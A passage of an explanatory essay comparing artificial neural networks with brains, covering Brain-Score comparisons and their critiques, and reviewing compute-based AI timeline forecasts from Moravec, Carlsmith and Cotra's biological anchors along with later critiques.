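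Gershman discusses only two cases, and neither is dropout or experience replay. Replay looks like a stronger example because it copies a particular mechanism. But the dates complicate this, since Long-Ji Lin described experience replay for reinforcement learning in 1992, and the earliest work that Hassabis and colleagues cite for the memory theory is from 1995.

### Backpropagation and the transformer

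The agents described earlier depend above all on backpropagation and the transformer, and the debt to neuroscience is hardest to find in these two.

Nobody knows exactly how synapses change during learning, but backpropagation is an unlikely candidate. *The brain as a blueprint* (Etter, 2025) reviews the reasons. One is the weight transport problem, which appears in the small network worked through at the start. To find how the error depended on the first neuron, the calculation multiplied the error at the output by 2, the weight of the forward connection. Signals generally cross a synapse in one direction, so a real neuron would need a separate path back with exactly the same strength as the path forward. Biologists have no evidence of such precise matching. Backpropagation also computes each layer's error from the output of the entire network, and it separates training from use, which brains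 probably don't do.

Networks can learn without the exact match. In feedback alignment, the error travels back through fixed random weights. If the 2 in the example were replaced by 0.5, the slope for the first neuron's output would be −0.2 instead of −0.8, which is too small but has the right sign. Some random weights will have the wrong sign at first, but the forward weights adjust during training until the feedback becomes useful. Another method sends the error back using only the sign of each forward weight, and has in some cases come close to backpropagation's accuracy on ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs. The brain may therefore do something with an effect similar to backpropagation's. Still, Etter considers backpropagation the state of the art for training artificial networks, and its inventors did not find it by studying synapses.

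Deep learning does owe a historical debt to people who studied the brain and mind. Hassabis and colleagues point out that a group of neuroscientists and cognitive scientists first appreciated what backpropagation implied for AI in the 1980s. Their interest in the mind led them to work on neural networks when most AI researchers preferred symbolic programs, though this contribution was not a discovery about the brain.

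The transformer's central operation is called attention, and Zador and colleagues describe attention-based networks as loosely inspired by attention in the brain, but the likeness is limited. Hassabis and colleagues describe primate visual attention as moving from one place to the next, and some early artificial systems copied this by taking a series of "glimpses" at an image. A transformer instead compares all the positions in a text with one another at the same time. *Better artificial intelligence does not mean better models of biology* (Linsley, Feng and Serre, 2025) describes transformers as attention circuits designed for the parallel processing of graphics chips.

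In April 2026, Zador, Fellous and colleagues restated the case for the brain's influence in *NeuroAI and Beyond*. They write that the major leaps in AI share a common origin in neuroscience, and that each took a specific insight from a specific finding. Their examples include convolutional networks, TD learning and the attention in transformers. But they also say that Sutton and Barto formalised the dopamine signal independently of Schultz, which makes TD learning a case of two fields reaching the same idea separately. They later complain that engineers use neuroscience as "loose metaphor rather than specific mechanism", which is close to Gershman's description.

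Advocates of brain-inspired AI have a better argument that does not depend on the details. Each new kind of network, from Rosenblatt's to the transformer, could do things its predecessors could not, and none came from making an older kind larger. If scaling stops producing progress, researchers will need another idea, and brains are one place to look for it. That is a reason to fund neuroscience, but no particular reason to expect the present method to produce the most capable agents.

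Both sides accept a more modest use of biology, which is to check algorithms that engineers have already invented. If neuroscientists later find evidence for such an algorithm in the brain, Gershman considers this a good clue that it is on the right track, at least for human-like intelligence. He calls this convergence, and adds that it is neither necessary nor sufficient for a good algorithm. Hassabis and colleagues count such validation among the benefits of neuroscience. This use of biology depends on whether trained networks and brains do similar things, regardless of where the idea came from.

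### How researchers score resemblance

A trained network has no unit that corresponds to a particular nerve cell, so researchers measure how well the network's activity predicts the brain's. *Scaling Laws for Task-Optimized Models of the Primate Visual Ventral Stream* (Gokce and Schrimpf, 2024) uses a typical version of this procedure, taken from the public benchmark Brain-Score.

Monkeys looked at 2,560 images while electrodes recorded activity in their visual cortex, including at 168 sites in the inferotemporal (IT) cortex, the last stage of the pathway for recognising objects. The researchers gave the same images to a network and noted the outputs a₁, a₂, … aₙ of the units in one of its layers. For each recording site they then looked for weights that would turn these outputs into the site's response:

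predicted response = w₁a₁ + w₂a₂ + … + wₙaₙ + b

They fitted the weights on 90 per cent of the images, predicted responses to the other 10 per cent, and calculated the correlation between predicted and actual responses. They repeated this ten times with different divisions of the images. Finally, they divided the correlation by the noise ceiling, an estimate of the best score any model could get. A neuron's response to the same image varies from one viewing to the next, so even a perfect model would fall short of a correlation of 1.

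Testing on held-out images prevents a network from scoring well just because the fit has memorised the data. But the score still depends heavily on the fitted weights. A high score means that the layer contains the information needed to predict the neurons' responses, in a form that a weighted sum can extract. The network may also contain much else, and may have arrived at that information by different steps from the brain's.

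### Encouraging results in vision and language

In *Performance-optimized hierarchical models predict neural responses in higher visual cortex*, Yamins, Hong and colleagues (2014) compared thousands of small convolutional networks with recordings from 168 sites in inferior temporal (IT) cortex. They used 5,760 images of objects such as chairs, boats and faces, placed on random backgrounds so the scenery gave no clue to the object. Networks that were better at naming the object's category were also better at predicting the neural responses. The correlation was 0.55 among networks with randomly chosen settings and 0.78 among networks from a search that selected for good recognition without using neural data.

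The team then built a larger network that matched human performance on these tasks. Its top layer predicted 48.5 per cent of the explainable variation at a typical IT site, nearly twice as much as the best earlier model, and its middle layers predicted responses in V4, the area that supplies most of IT's input. Yamins and colleagues also tested an imaginary model that had perfect knowledge of the category labels. It predicted the IT neurons less well than the network did, which suggests that the network's success depended on something about its layered processing as well as on category information.

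This result changed how neuroscientists thought about deep learning. According to Saxe, Nelli and Summerfield (2020), many researchers were excited that deep networks might offer theories of perception, cognition and action in which the computations are learned from experience. The result also suggested to AI researchers that a network trained only to do a task well might arrive at the brain's solution.

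Schrimpf, Blank and colleagues (2021), in *The neural architecture of language*, extended the method to people and language. They compared 43 language models with three sets of recordings: brain scans of people reading short passages, brain scans of people listening to stories, and signals from electrodes on the brains of people reading sentences word by word. GPT2-xl, an early transformer from OpenAI, performed best overall. It scored close to 100 per cent of the noise ceiling on both sets of reading data and 32 per cent on the stories.

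These percentages sound more impressive than the raw correlations. The ceiling for the passages was only 0.32, so a score of 100 per cent there means a correlation of about 0.32, which accounts for about a tenth of the variation in the recordings (0.32² ≈ 0.10). For the stories the ceiling was 0.20, and 32 per cent of that is a correlation of about 0.06. The model captured nearly all of the predictable variation in the reading data, but most of the variation was unpredictable.

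Models that were better at predicting the next word also tended to have higher brain scores, with a correlation of 0.44. Performance on the other language tasks in the study showed no such relation, and Schrimpf and colleagues concluded that the brain's language system is built for prediction. But models with random weights, which could not predict words, also scored well above chance. The researchers see this as a sign that a network's architecture contributes to its likeness to the brain. A more sceptical reading is that a regression can predict brain activity better than chance from any large set of varied responses to words.

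The designers of GPT2-xl had not tried to imitate the cortex, yet it matched the recordings better than many older kinds of network.

### Better recognisers, worse models of the cortex

By 2023, the most accurate vision networks were no longer the ones that best matched the brain, which counts against the idea that good performance leads a network toward the brain's solution. In *Performance-optimized deep neural networks are evolving into worse models of inferotemporal visual cortex*, Linsley, Rodriguez and colleagues (2023) tested 135 networks against recordings from two monkeys. Networks that were more accurate on ImageNet tended to predict the neurons' activity less well. One network with 74.3 per cent accuracy predicted it as well as another with 84.9 per cent. Training methods that researchers had considered more natural, such as learning without labels, made no difference.

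The recordings also suggested a reason for the decline. Because the monkeys fixated on many points in each picture, the researchers could map which parts made the neurons respond. The neurons responded strongly to faces, other objects and things associated with faces, whereas the best-fitting units in the most accurate networks responded strongly to the background. Each monkey saw only 14 pictures, and the electrodes were in areas known for their response to faces, so this experiment alone is weak evidence about IT as a whole. But the researchers found the same decline in three other sets of IT recordings from Brain-Score.

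In 2025 Linsley and colleagues repeated the comparison with several hundred networks from a decade of computer vision. On the Brain-Score data, the best match to IT improved with accuracy up to about 70 per cent on ImageNet, then declined. At that peak, networks explained about half of the variation in the neurons' responses. Of the networks tested, 111 recognised objects as accurately as people and four did so more accurately. One of those four, released in 2023, matched IT no better than a small network from 2019 designed for mobile phones. The trend describes only the best match at each level of accuracy, so some networks may have improved at recognition without becoming less brain-like.

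Scale alone may not be to blame for the decline. Gokce and Schrimpf trained more than 600 networks themselves under controlled conditions, while both studies by Linsley's group used networks that other people had trained in all sorts of ways. They fitted one curve to the average match with neural recordings and another to the match with behaviour, meaning how closely a network's confusions between objects resembled those of primates:

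neural score = 0.48 − 0.55 × (C / 10¹³)^(−0.16)

behavioural score = 1 − 1.4 × (C / 10¹³)^(−0.06)

Here C is the training compute in FLOP. The curves give these values:

| Training compute | Neural score | Behavioural score |
|---|---|---|
| 10¹⁶ FLOP | 0.30 | 0.08 |
| 10¹⁹ FLOP | 0.42 | 0.39 |
| 10²² FLOP (extrapolated) | 0.46 | 0.60 |

The neural score levels off at 0.48 without falling, while the behavioural score keeps rising. A network's mistakes can therefore become more like a primate's while its inner workings get hardly any closer. It is still unsettled whether larger networks get worse at predicting cortical activity or merely stop improving, but neither study gives reason to think that current scaling methods will close the gap.

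### What does a good prediction prove?

Jeffrey Bowers and colleagues (2023), in *Deep Problems with Neural Network Models of Human Vision*, object to this way of testing. In ordinary photographs, shape, texture and surroundings tend to go together. A network that recognises a cat by its fur can therefore predict the activity of a neuron that responds to the cat's outline, and the score will not show the difference. To find out which feature matters, an experimenter has to change one and keep the others the same, as psychologists do. Bowers and colleagues argue that deep networks account for almost none of the findings from such experiments.

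Yamins and colleagues used images with random backgrounds, which prevented networks from using scenery to identify an object. This deals with one version of the problem but does not separate shape from texture. Later evidence has mostly supported Bowers. Linsley's group asked people to mark the parts of an image that helped them recognise an object, and compared these maps with the pixels that mattered to each network. The best-matching network accounted for about half of the variation in the human maps. More accurate networks matched the human maps less well, and often relied on background textures or even watermarks. The group acknowledges that networks struggle to reproduce visual illusions without extra tricks.

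Tal Golan and colleagues replied that deep networks are a language for expressing many hypotheses, rather than a single hypothesis. If one network turns out to rely on texture, that refutes only that network, and researchers can build another. James DiCarlo, Yamins and others also defended common benchmarks, which test every model on actual images and let anyone compare the results. A 2023 experiment by Linsley and colleagues supports the reply. They trained six networks to recognise objects while also giving weight to the parts of an image that people considered important. These "harmonized" networks predicted IT significantly better than any of the others, which suggests that the usual training was more responsible than the architecture for the other networks' weaker predictions.

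The reply works well as a defence of deep networks as tools for neuroscience, but it is less useful for forecasting AI. Forecasters who appeal to resemblance rely on networks built for performance becoming brain-like without human guidance, which the harmonized networks needed. Researchers can also infer less from a network's match to the brain the more freely they can adjust the network to produce it.

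### Data, energy and learning after deployment

Networks and brains differ in ways that have practical consequences for agents, most obviously in how much data they need. Alex Warstadt and colleagues, who organised a 2023 contest for training language models on small amounts of text, wrote that children can acquire language from fewer than 100 million words. K2-Horizon was pretrained on 15.1 trillion tokens. At about three-quarters of a word per token, that is more than 100,000 times as many words.

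The comparison is not quite fair, because K2-Horizon also learned programming and expert-level science from that material, which no child does. Children also get a great deal of information from their senses, and they do not start from random weights. Zador and colleagues (2026) point out that evolution gives the brain a general plan of its connections before any experience begins. In a small example of such a head start, Gokce and Schrimpf found that a network with recurrent connections, which feed activity back as the brain's do, matched the brain relatively well after training on few images. With more images, other designs caught up. Built-in structure can therefore replace data, but it helps less when developers already have plenty of data.

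Training a large model also takes far more energy than running a brain. A human brain runs on about 20 watts, or 3.5 megawatt-hours over its first twenty years. In 2022 Zador and colleagues put the energy for training GPT-3 at over 1,000 megawatt-hours, enough to run about 285 brains for those twenty years. By 2026 the estimate for a frontier model was around 50,000 megawatt-hours, enough for about 14,000 brains. But a company can copy a trained model as often as it likes, whereas every person has to learn from the beginning. The training energy per user may be small when millions of people use a model, so this gap limits who can build such models more than what the models can do.

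Zador and colleagues attribute the inefficiency both to the design of networks and to hardware that moves data between separate memory and processors. They say that only about 0.1 per cent of the brain's neurons are active at any moment, while transformers use all their billions of parameters at every step. That is no longer true of all transformers. The largest K2-Horizon model uses about 6 per cent of its parameters for each token, which is still a far larger share than the brain's but shows engineers moving towards sparser activity to cut costs. Gershman once suggested to the directors of a new Harvard institute that if they really wanted biologically inspired AI, they should limit its computers to the power of a light bulb, but they did not take his advice.

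For a long-running agent, learning after deployment probably matters most. The hippocampus can store an episode after one or a few exposures. New glasses make the reflex that keeps the eyes steady during head movements slightly wrong, and the brain recalibrates it over hours to days. The weights of a deployed K2-Horizon model stay fixed, and its context holds the equivalent of about 43 hours of continuous speech at 150 words a minute.

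Zador and colleagues regard longer contexts, stored documents and similar additions as workarounds that imitate memory without any real learning. They note that a model's weights can be updated on new material, but only offline and with damage to what the model already knows. For many jobs a workaround is good enough. An agent can write down a customer's address and look it up later as well as any person could. A skill is harder to write down, such as the feel for a particular machine that a factory worker gets over several months. METR's time horizons grew from minutes to many hours without this kind of learning, so its absence has not stopped progress. But the longest tasks METR recorded are still short compared with the months a new employee takes to become fully useful.

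### Does resemblance predict capability?

In experiments by Yamins and colleagues on earlier, weaker vision networks, the networks that recognised objects better also tended to be better at predicting activity in the inferior temporal (IT) cortex. This relationship often fails among today's most accurate networks, because recognition has continued to improve while the match with the cortex has stalled or declined.

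Even in the earlier period, capability led to resemblance more reliably than the other way round. Yamins and colleagues ran one search for networks that recognised objects well and another for networks that predicted IT well. The best recognisers predicted the neurons as well as the networks chosen for that purpose, but the latter were not as good at recognition. The harmonized networks, a second example, became much more like the cortex without losing accuracy, but Linsley and colleagues do not claim that they became better at recognising ordinary photographs. Their reactions to images altered to fool them did become more human-like, so likeness to the brain may bring some benefits that accuracy scores don't measure.

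The subjects in these experiments looked at pictures, read sentences or listened to stories for a few minutes. None of the experiments involved an agent, and nobody compared a network with the brain of someone planning a journey or debugging a program. Forecasters therefore have no measurements to support the argument that current agents will succeed because they plan as people do.

The differences may even count slightly against the forecast. People learn with a tiny fraction of the words and energy that K2-Horizon's developers or their competitors use, and they keep learning for decades. If somebody worked out how people do this and built a system that learned the same way, it might not be deep learning in its present form.

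## Can the brain's computing power be used to date human-level AI?

Even if artificial networks do not work like brains, a forecaster can estimate how much computation a brain performs, or how much went into producing one, and then project when someone will be able to afford that much. Both the estimate and the projection can be wrong, and the largest known error in the most influential forecast of this kind was unrelated to the brain.

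### Moravec's estimate from the retina

Engineers had programmed computers to detect edges and motion in video by the 1980s, and the retina, the thin layer of nerve tissue at the back of the eye, does something similar. Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, used this overlap to set a rate of exchange between nerve tissue and computer instructions. Moravec (1998), in *When will computer hardware match the human brain?*, reasoned as follows:

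- The retina reports on about a million patches of the image ten times a second.
- A robot vision program needs about 100 instructions for each such report, so matching the retina takes 10⁶ × 10 × 100 = 10⁹ instructions a second.
- The brain has about 100,000 times the volume of the retina, so matching the brain takes about 10¹⁴ instructions a second.

Moravec checked his estimate of the brain's computing power against Deep Blue, which processed chess moves at a speed equivalent to 3 × 10¹² instructions a second, about a thirtieth of his figure for the brain. He found it plausible that Garry Kasparov could apply a thirtieth of his brainpower to chess, but the check is weak because nobody had measured that fraction. He then used the falling price of computers to predict that cheap machines with enough power to match the brain would appear in the 2020s.

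Moravec's estimate of the brain's computing power had already risen a hundredfold. In *Robot Predictions Evolution* (2004), he recalls starting in the 1970s with 10¹² operations a second, based on a comparison of switching in the brain with switching in circuits. In the 1980s he scaled up an estimate for the retina by number of neurons and got 10¹³. Scaling by volume instead gave 10¹⁴, because neurons in the brain tend to be much larger than those in the retina.

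Moravec's price curve held up well. Grace (2015) found that a billion FLOP/s cost about $3, while the curve implied about $1. By 2020 a graphics card costing around $10,000 could perform up to 10¹⁴ FLOP/s. But no machine had human-level intelligence, because hardware that could run such a mind is of little use without the software.

The same thing had happened to an earlier forecast. Yudkowsky (2021), in *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines*, recalls that Moravec's 1988 book *Mind Children* projected strong AI for about 2010, when supercomputers would reach 10¹³ operations a second. By Moravec's own account, several supercomputers had passed that speed by the early 2000s. He could reply that nobody let roboticists use them, and he had predicted in 1998 that owners of such expensive machines would find better uses for them than imitating a person. He also expected large computers "at the factory"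 to train programs that smaller machines would then run, but his dates left out the computation needed for that training.

### Carlsmith's range for the brain

Carlsmith (2020), in *New Report on How Much Computational Power It Takes*, re-examined the brain's side of the calculation for Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation now called Coefficient Giving. He consulted more than 30 experts and asked how many FLOP/s would be enough to perform any cognitive task a brain can, given the right software. He compares this to counting the bricks in an old bridge. If it has 100,000 bricks, that many are enough to cross the river, but a better engineer might need far fewer.

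He puts most weight on the "mechanistic method", which adds up the computation needed to model the signals between neurons. The brain has about 10¹¹ neurons and 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ synapses, the connections between them. He thinks a neuron fires 0.1 to 1 times a second on average, so 10¹³ to 10¹⁵ signals cross synapses every second. If modelling each signal takes 1 to 100 FLOP, the total is 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ FLOP/s. He also allows 100 to 1,000,000 FLOP/s per neuron for modelling whether it fires, which gives the same range. Learning and other kinds of chemical signalling matter too, but he guesses that they would not add enough to change this range.

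The functional method resembles Moravec's. It estimates the computation needed to approximate the work of one part of the brain, then scales up to the whole. Carlsmith's calculation for vision starts with a network that classifies an image in 10⁹ FLOP, or 10¹⁰ FLOP/s at ten images a second. If fully human performance took 100 times as much computation, and the brain devoted between 0.01 and 0.1 per cent of its capacity to the task, the whole brain would come to 10¹⁵ to 10¹⁶ FLOP/s. Carlsmith calls his values for the multiplier and the percentage "very made-up". If he uses a modern neural network model of the retina instead, the estimate rises to between 10¹⁶ and 10²⁰ FLOP/s.

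A third method starts from the minimum energy that physics requires to erase a bit of information. Given this minimum, an idealised computer running on the brain's 20 watts could perform at most about 10²¹ ordinary FLOP/s. A computer might strictly need more than this to match the brain, because the brain need not work by operations that erase bits, but Carlsmith doubts that it would. He also mentions comparisons based on how quickly the brain moves information, which range from 10¹⁴ or less to about 3 × 10¹⁷.

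The estimates differ by so much because neuroscientists do not know which details of a neuron affect the brain's performance. They cannot reliably measure how a neuron turns its inputs into an output in a behaving animal, and often cannot tell what task a group of neurons is carrying out. Treating each signal as one multiplication gives an estimate near the bottom of the range, while assuming that every neuron needs its own deep network may give 10²¹ FLOP/s. Carlsmith concludes that 10¹⁵ FLOP/s is more likely than not to be enough to match the brain's performance, and gives less than a 10 per cent chance that more than 10²¹ is required.

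### Cotra's biological anchors

Ajeya Cotra, a colleague of Carlsmith's, used his estimate to address the cost that Moravec had left out, that of training. In *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors*, Cotra (2020) estimates how much compute it would take to train transformative AI with the algorithms of 2020, and then projects when a developer will be able to afford it. She defines transformative AI as AI whose effect on the world is at least as great as that of the industrial revolution.

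The estimates that drive her forecast are for a neural network about as powerful as a brain. She multiplies Carlsmith's 10¹⁵ by ten, to allow for engineers being less efficient than nature. The model therefore performs F = 10¹⁶ FLOP per subjective second, which is the time it needs to take in as much as a person does in a second. A network built like those of 2020 would then have about P = 3 × 10¹⁴ parameters, slightly fewer than the brain has synapses. Its training compute is

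C = F × H × K × P^α

where K × P^α is the number of training examples and H is the length of each in subjective seconds. When Cotra works through a smaller case, she sets K to 1,700 and α to 0.8. With those values the brain-sized model needs about 6.5 × 10¹⁴ examples. If each lasts nine hours, or 32,000 seconds, the total is 10¹⁶ × 32,000 × 6.5 × 10¹⁴, or about 2 × 10³⁵ FLOP. Cotra used a range for every input instead of a single value, and her median for examples of around this length was 3 × 10³⁴.

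H is the effective horizon, the amount of experience it takes to tell whether a change to the model has made it better or worse. It can be as short as one token for predicting the next word, but might be a year for running a company, if you can't tell whether the decisions were good until you see the year's results. Cotra calls H her biggest source of uncertainty and considers anything from one second to several years plausible.

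Cotra's case for a long horizon starts from how inefficiently neural networks learn. DeepMind's AlphaStar practised the video game StarCraft for the equivalent of 400,000 years, whereas professional players train for a few. A transformative model would probably have to pick up new skills about as efficiently as a person. Cotra doubts that researchers can write a learning algorithm that good by hand, so they would have to train a model to learn well. Evolution produced animals that learn well, but it selected designs by whether the animals survived and reproduced, which took months or years for each animal.

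Developers may be able to avoid such long examples. They can train a model to imitate experts, let people reward steps that usually lead to good results later, or break a long chain of reasoning into short steps. Short-term skill may even be enough by itself. A game of Dota 2 lasts about 20 minutes, but OpenAI's program learned to play it well with a horizon of about two minutes, because its excellent close combat made up for mediocre strategy.

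Cotra therefore made three versions of the neural-network anchor. The horizon runs from 1 second to 17 minutes in the short version, from 17 minutes to 12 days in the medium one, and from 12 days to 32 years in the long one. She calculated her other three anchors differently:

- For the lifetime anchor, she multiplied the brain's 10¹⁵ FLOP/s by 10⁹ seconds, or 32 years, and got 10²⁴ FLOP. She then raised this about a thousandfold, partly because networks need more data than people and lack a baby's inherited head start.
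- For the genome anchor, she kept the brain-sized computation and a horizon of 1 to 32 years, but set the number of parameters to 7.5 × 10⁸, the number of bytes in the human genome. Evolution searched through compact genomes rather than through all possible brains, and developers might be able to do the same.
- For the evolution anchor, she multiplied the 10¹⁶ seconds since the first neurons by the computation of all the nervous systems alive at a typical moment. She represented these by 10²¹ creatures like nematode worms, performing 10⁴ FLOP/s each. The product is 10¹⁶ × 10²⁵ = 10⁴¹ FLOP.

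| Anchor | Median training compute, 2020 algorithms | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | 10²⁸ FLOP | 5% |
| Neural network, short horizon | 10³¹ FLOP | 20% |
| Genome | 3 × 10³³ FLOP | 10% |
| Neural network, medium horizon | 3 × 10³⁴ FLOP | 30% |
| Neural network, long horizon | 10³⁸ FLOP | 15% |
| Evolution | 10⁴¹ FLOP | 10% |
| More than any of these | no estimate | 10% |

The weights are Cotra's judgements. She gave little weight to the lifetime anchor because it implied that a company could already have trained transformative AI for a modest sum, and no company had. For the same reason, she ruled out values below the 10²³ FLOP used for AlphaStar and gave less probability to values up to 10²⁷, which moved the anchor's median from 10²⁷ to 10²⁸.

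She had a similar argument against the genome anchor. If that anchor were right, a model that learns an unfamiliar video game as quickly as a person would cost only a few million dollars to train. Researchers had tried to build models that learn new skills quickly, but none of those models could do that. At the other extreme, she doubted that developers would need as much computation as evolution, since AlphaStar's training used less computation than one second of evolution.

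### From computation to a date

According to Epoch AI, a research group that studies AI trends, Cotra used three trends to project when each amount of computation would become affordable. In her projection, spending on the largest training run doubles every two years after 2025, up to 1 per cent of the GDP of the largest economy. The price of computation halves about every two and a half years, until it has fallen by a factor of a million. Better algorithms halve the computation needed every two to three years, up to a limit that depends on the anchor.

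Cotra's model combined these trends with the weighted anchors and gave a 10 per cent chance of transformative AI by 2031, 50 per cent by 2052 and about 78 per cent by 2100. She rounded the median to 2050. She thought the model gave too much probability to the near future, because regulation or other obstacles might cause delays, and too little to the far future, because researchers would probably have found other routes by then.

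A simplified version shows how sensitive the date is to growth. If effective compute grows by a factor of g each year, a gap of n orders of magnitude (factors of ten) closes in

n / log₁₀(g) years.

A gap of twelve orders of magnitude closes in about 22 years if g is 3.6 and in about 12 years if g is 10.7. A tenfold error in the size of the gap moves the date by less than two years at the slower rate and by about one year at the faster. An error in the brain estimate leads to a larger error in training compute, because a higher estimate raises both the compute needed for each second and the number of examples. If Carlsmith's 10¹⁵ is too low by a factor of 100, training compute goes up by a factor of about 4,000, which delays the date by six or seven years at the slower rate.

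### What the 2026 review found

Even people who admired the report soon thought its dates were too late. In 2022, Cotra moved her median to 2040. A year later, Tom Davidson published a version of the model in which AI speeds up AI research, which brought the median forward from 2053 to 2043. In *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, Alexander (2026) asks why even 2043 now seems late to many forecasters. He relies on John Crox, who in 2025 compared Davidson's inputs with Epoch AI's measurements for 2020 to 2025 and with companies' plans for the next few years.

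Cotra and Davidson predicted the growth of spending and the fall in hardware prices fairly accurately, but they did not account for companies making their training runs longer. Their largest error was in algorithmic efficiency, which they expected to improve by about 30 per cent a year. Epoch AI's figure was about 200 per cent, or a factor of 3.0. Since raw compute grows 3.6 times a year, effective compute grows about 10.7 times a year. When Crox put the measured values into Davidson's model, it gave a date of 2030.

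Alexander says that Cotra and Davidson had expected total growth of 3.6 times a year, the same figure he gives for measured growth in raw compute alone. The trends in Epoch AI's summary of Cotra suggest only about 2.4 times a year, the product of 1.41 (spending doubling every two years), 1.32 (the price of compute halving every two and a half years) and 1.3 (a 30 per cent annual gain from algorithms). At that rate, it takes about 30 years to get from the roughly 10²³ FLOP that trained GPT-3 in 2020 to the medium-horizon median, which is very close to Cotra's own date. The agreement is partly luck, because this calculation leaves out the faster rise in spending that she expected before 2025.

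The choice of figure affects how much of the error is attributed to algorithms. If the expected growth was 3.6, algorithmic progress accounts for about three-quarters of the shortfall on a logarithmic scale. If the expected growth was 2.4, algorithmic progress accounts for a little over half, and raw compute for nearly all the rest. Alexander suggests that correcting algorithmic progress alone would have brought the forecast very close. In the simplified calculation, a gap of twelve orders of magnitude would then close in about 13 years if his figure of 3.6 is right, or 16 years if 2.4 is right, compared with 12 years when every input is corrected.

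### How fast do algorithms improve?

Cotra wrote that she had spent less time on algorithmic progress than on any other main part of the model. She relied mostly on a 2020 study by Danny Hernandez and Tom Brown, who retrained six image-recognition networks from 2012 to 2019 and measured how much compute each needed to match AlexNet, the network Krizhevsky and Sutskever trained in 2012. The newest network needed 44 times less compute, which means the compute required halved about every 16 months. An earlier study by Grace covered six fields, mostly outside machine learning, and Paul Christiano read its results as halving times between 13 and 36 months.

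Cotra then assumed slower progress than Hernandez and Brown had found. Researchers can work directly on a standard test such as image recognition, but not on transformative AI, because nobody has built it. She also thought they might have to make progress on several separate problems, such as vision, language and movement, before the total computing power needed halved. These reasons were sensible, but later evidence suggested the opposite. According to Alexander, measured rates vary by a factor of ten depending on the task. Researchers have already found most of the easy efficiency gains on old tasks like matching AlexNet, while more remain at the frontier.

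The next table keeps the growth of raw compute at the measured 3.6 times a year and changes only the rate for algorithms.

| Source of the rate | Algorithmic gain per year | Time to close twelve orders of magnitude |
|---|---|---|
| Cotra's assumption | 1.3 times | 18 years |
| Hernandez and Brown | 1.7 times | 15 years |
| Fastest rate Christiano saw in Grace's study | 1.9 times | 14 years |
| Epoch AI | 3.0 times | 12 years |

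If the rate depends on the task, no single value is correct. A forecaster needs the rate for transformative AI, but for now can only guess which existing task it will resemble. The rate may also be rising. If METR is right about the recent acceleration at Anthropic, even the 200 per cent figure could soon be out of date.

### Yudkowsky's objection

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher who has written about the risks of AI since the early 2000s, thinks this kind of forecast cannot work. In an imaginary dialogue with Moravec, he argues that the date of AGI depends on how much computing power is available, how much researchers know about intelligence, and how much computing power they would need at each level of knowledge. The forecast fails if any one of these is unknown. Moravec could plot the available computing power on a graph, but researchers' knowledge is much harder to measure, and hardly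 anyone has any idea how the computing power required depends on it.

Yudkowsky is also confident that a skilled designer could match a human mind with fewer operations than the brain usefully performs. Because neurons are slow, the brain has to use vast numbers of them in parallel. A computer can do a billion sequential steps per second, and a fast sequential machine can imitate a parallel one much more easily than the reverse. Neurons are also noisy, and by his estimate the brain uses about half a million times the thermodynamic minimum energy for its computation.

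Cotra, by contrast, assumed that a machine would need ten times more computation than the brain. She had some evidence for this from Christiano, who found that human inventions typically used 10 to 1,000 times more energy than their natural counterparts. But Christiano compared machines that engineers had already built, while Yudkowsky is talking about what a good enough engineer could build. Cotra's report is about the algorithms of 2020, so both could be right. Yudkowsky's argument does not establish when anyone will find the better design.

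Today's agents need much less computation to run than Cotra expected of a transformative model. The largest K2-Horizon model needs roughly 2.5 × 10¹¹ FLOP/s to read at a human pace of four words a second, counting one multiplication and one addition per token for each of its 24 billion active parameters. That is about 4,000 times less than Carlsmith's estimate for the brain and 40,000 times less than Cotra's for a transformative model. If a network of this size reached AGI, it would be strong evidence for Yudkowsky's view. So far, it shows only that much useful work can be done with far less computation than a whole brain performs.

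Yudkowsky also expected researchers to discover a new approach that would make such calculations irrelevant, just as the aeroplane made earlier forecasts about flight irrelevant. Alexander finds that no such approach had appeared by 2026. He considers the shift around 2024 to letting models compute for longer on each problem important, but too small to qualify. He credits Yudkowsky with a related argument that AGI would arrive before Cotra's date, either because deep learning succeeded sooner than she expected or because someone found a better method. Most forecasters now expect AGI before that date because of deep learning.

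### Karnofsky's reply

In *"Biological anchors" is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines*, Karnofsky accepts many of the criticisms. He thinks developers are unlikely to build transformative AI in one enormous training run and expects them to improve it gradually through many commercial systems. He also agrees that computing power may not be the only obstacle, since finding a way to give a model millions of attempts at a task such as scientific research could take decades. He contrasts the method with a climate model, which is meant to include every major influence on temperature.

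He uses Cotra's work to judge which dates would be surprising. If her trends hold, by 2060 companies could afford almost any training run anyone has seriously proposed, and researchers would have had 40 years to remove other obstacles. He therefore gave transformative AI a 50 per cent chance by 2060 and said he would struggle to understand an estimate below 25 per cent or above 75. He put the chance by 2036 at 10 per cent or more, but had little sympathy for estimates above 50. He put the chance by 2100 at two in three.

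This is a reasonable use of a rough model, and it partly answers Yudkowsky. Someone who does not know which design will work can still say that a shortage of computing power is unlikely to prevent human-level AI for long. The argument is stronger against very late dates than against very early ones, because a design that needs less computing power would bring the date forward.

Karnofsky's bounds nonetheless depend on the same growth rates as Cotra's median, so the error in algorithmic progress moved both. He expected that by 2100 companies would be able to afford as much computation as evolution had used. If effective compute had kept growing by a factor of 10.7 a year from 2020, they would be able to afford it in about 2037. He ruled out a probability above 50 per cent by 2036 partly because long-horizon training would still be too expensive, but at the measured rate it would not be.

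### Nostalgebraist's point about the inputs

The blogger Nostalgebraist argued that Cotra's elaborate calculation mostly restated an assumption that computing would keep getting cheaper. If it does, companies will eventually be able to afford the computation required by any anchor, even a rerun of evolution. Alexander does not think this refutes the forecast, because every forecast has background assumptions and Cotra still had to calculate when there would be enough computation. Nostalgebraist also noted in passing that the forecast for algorithms, which turned out to be the most important input, depended on one paper about image recognition.

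Cotra put a lot of effort into the anchors, but Alexander reports that removing all of them except the medium-horizon network hardly changes the result, because the high and low ones cancel out. The next table ignores limits on spending and shows when compute, starting from 10²³ FLOP in 2020, would reach each median.

| Anchor | Growth of 3.6 times a year | Growth of 10.7 times a year |
|---|---|---|
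| Lifetime | 2029 | 2025 |
| Short horizon | 2034 | 2028 |
| Genome | 2039 | 2030 |
| Medium horizon | 2041 | 2031 |
| Long horizon | 2047 | 2035 |
| Evolution | 2052 | 2037 |

At the faster rate, anchors that differ by a factor of ten trillion give dates only twelve years apart. A forecaster who knew nothing about biology and picked a random number between 10²⁸ and 10⁴¹ would have got a date in the same period. Alexander gives the evolution anchor as 10⁴⁵ FLOP, ten thousand times Cotra's figure, but even that would delay the date in the last row by only about four years.

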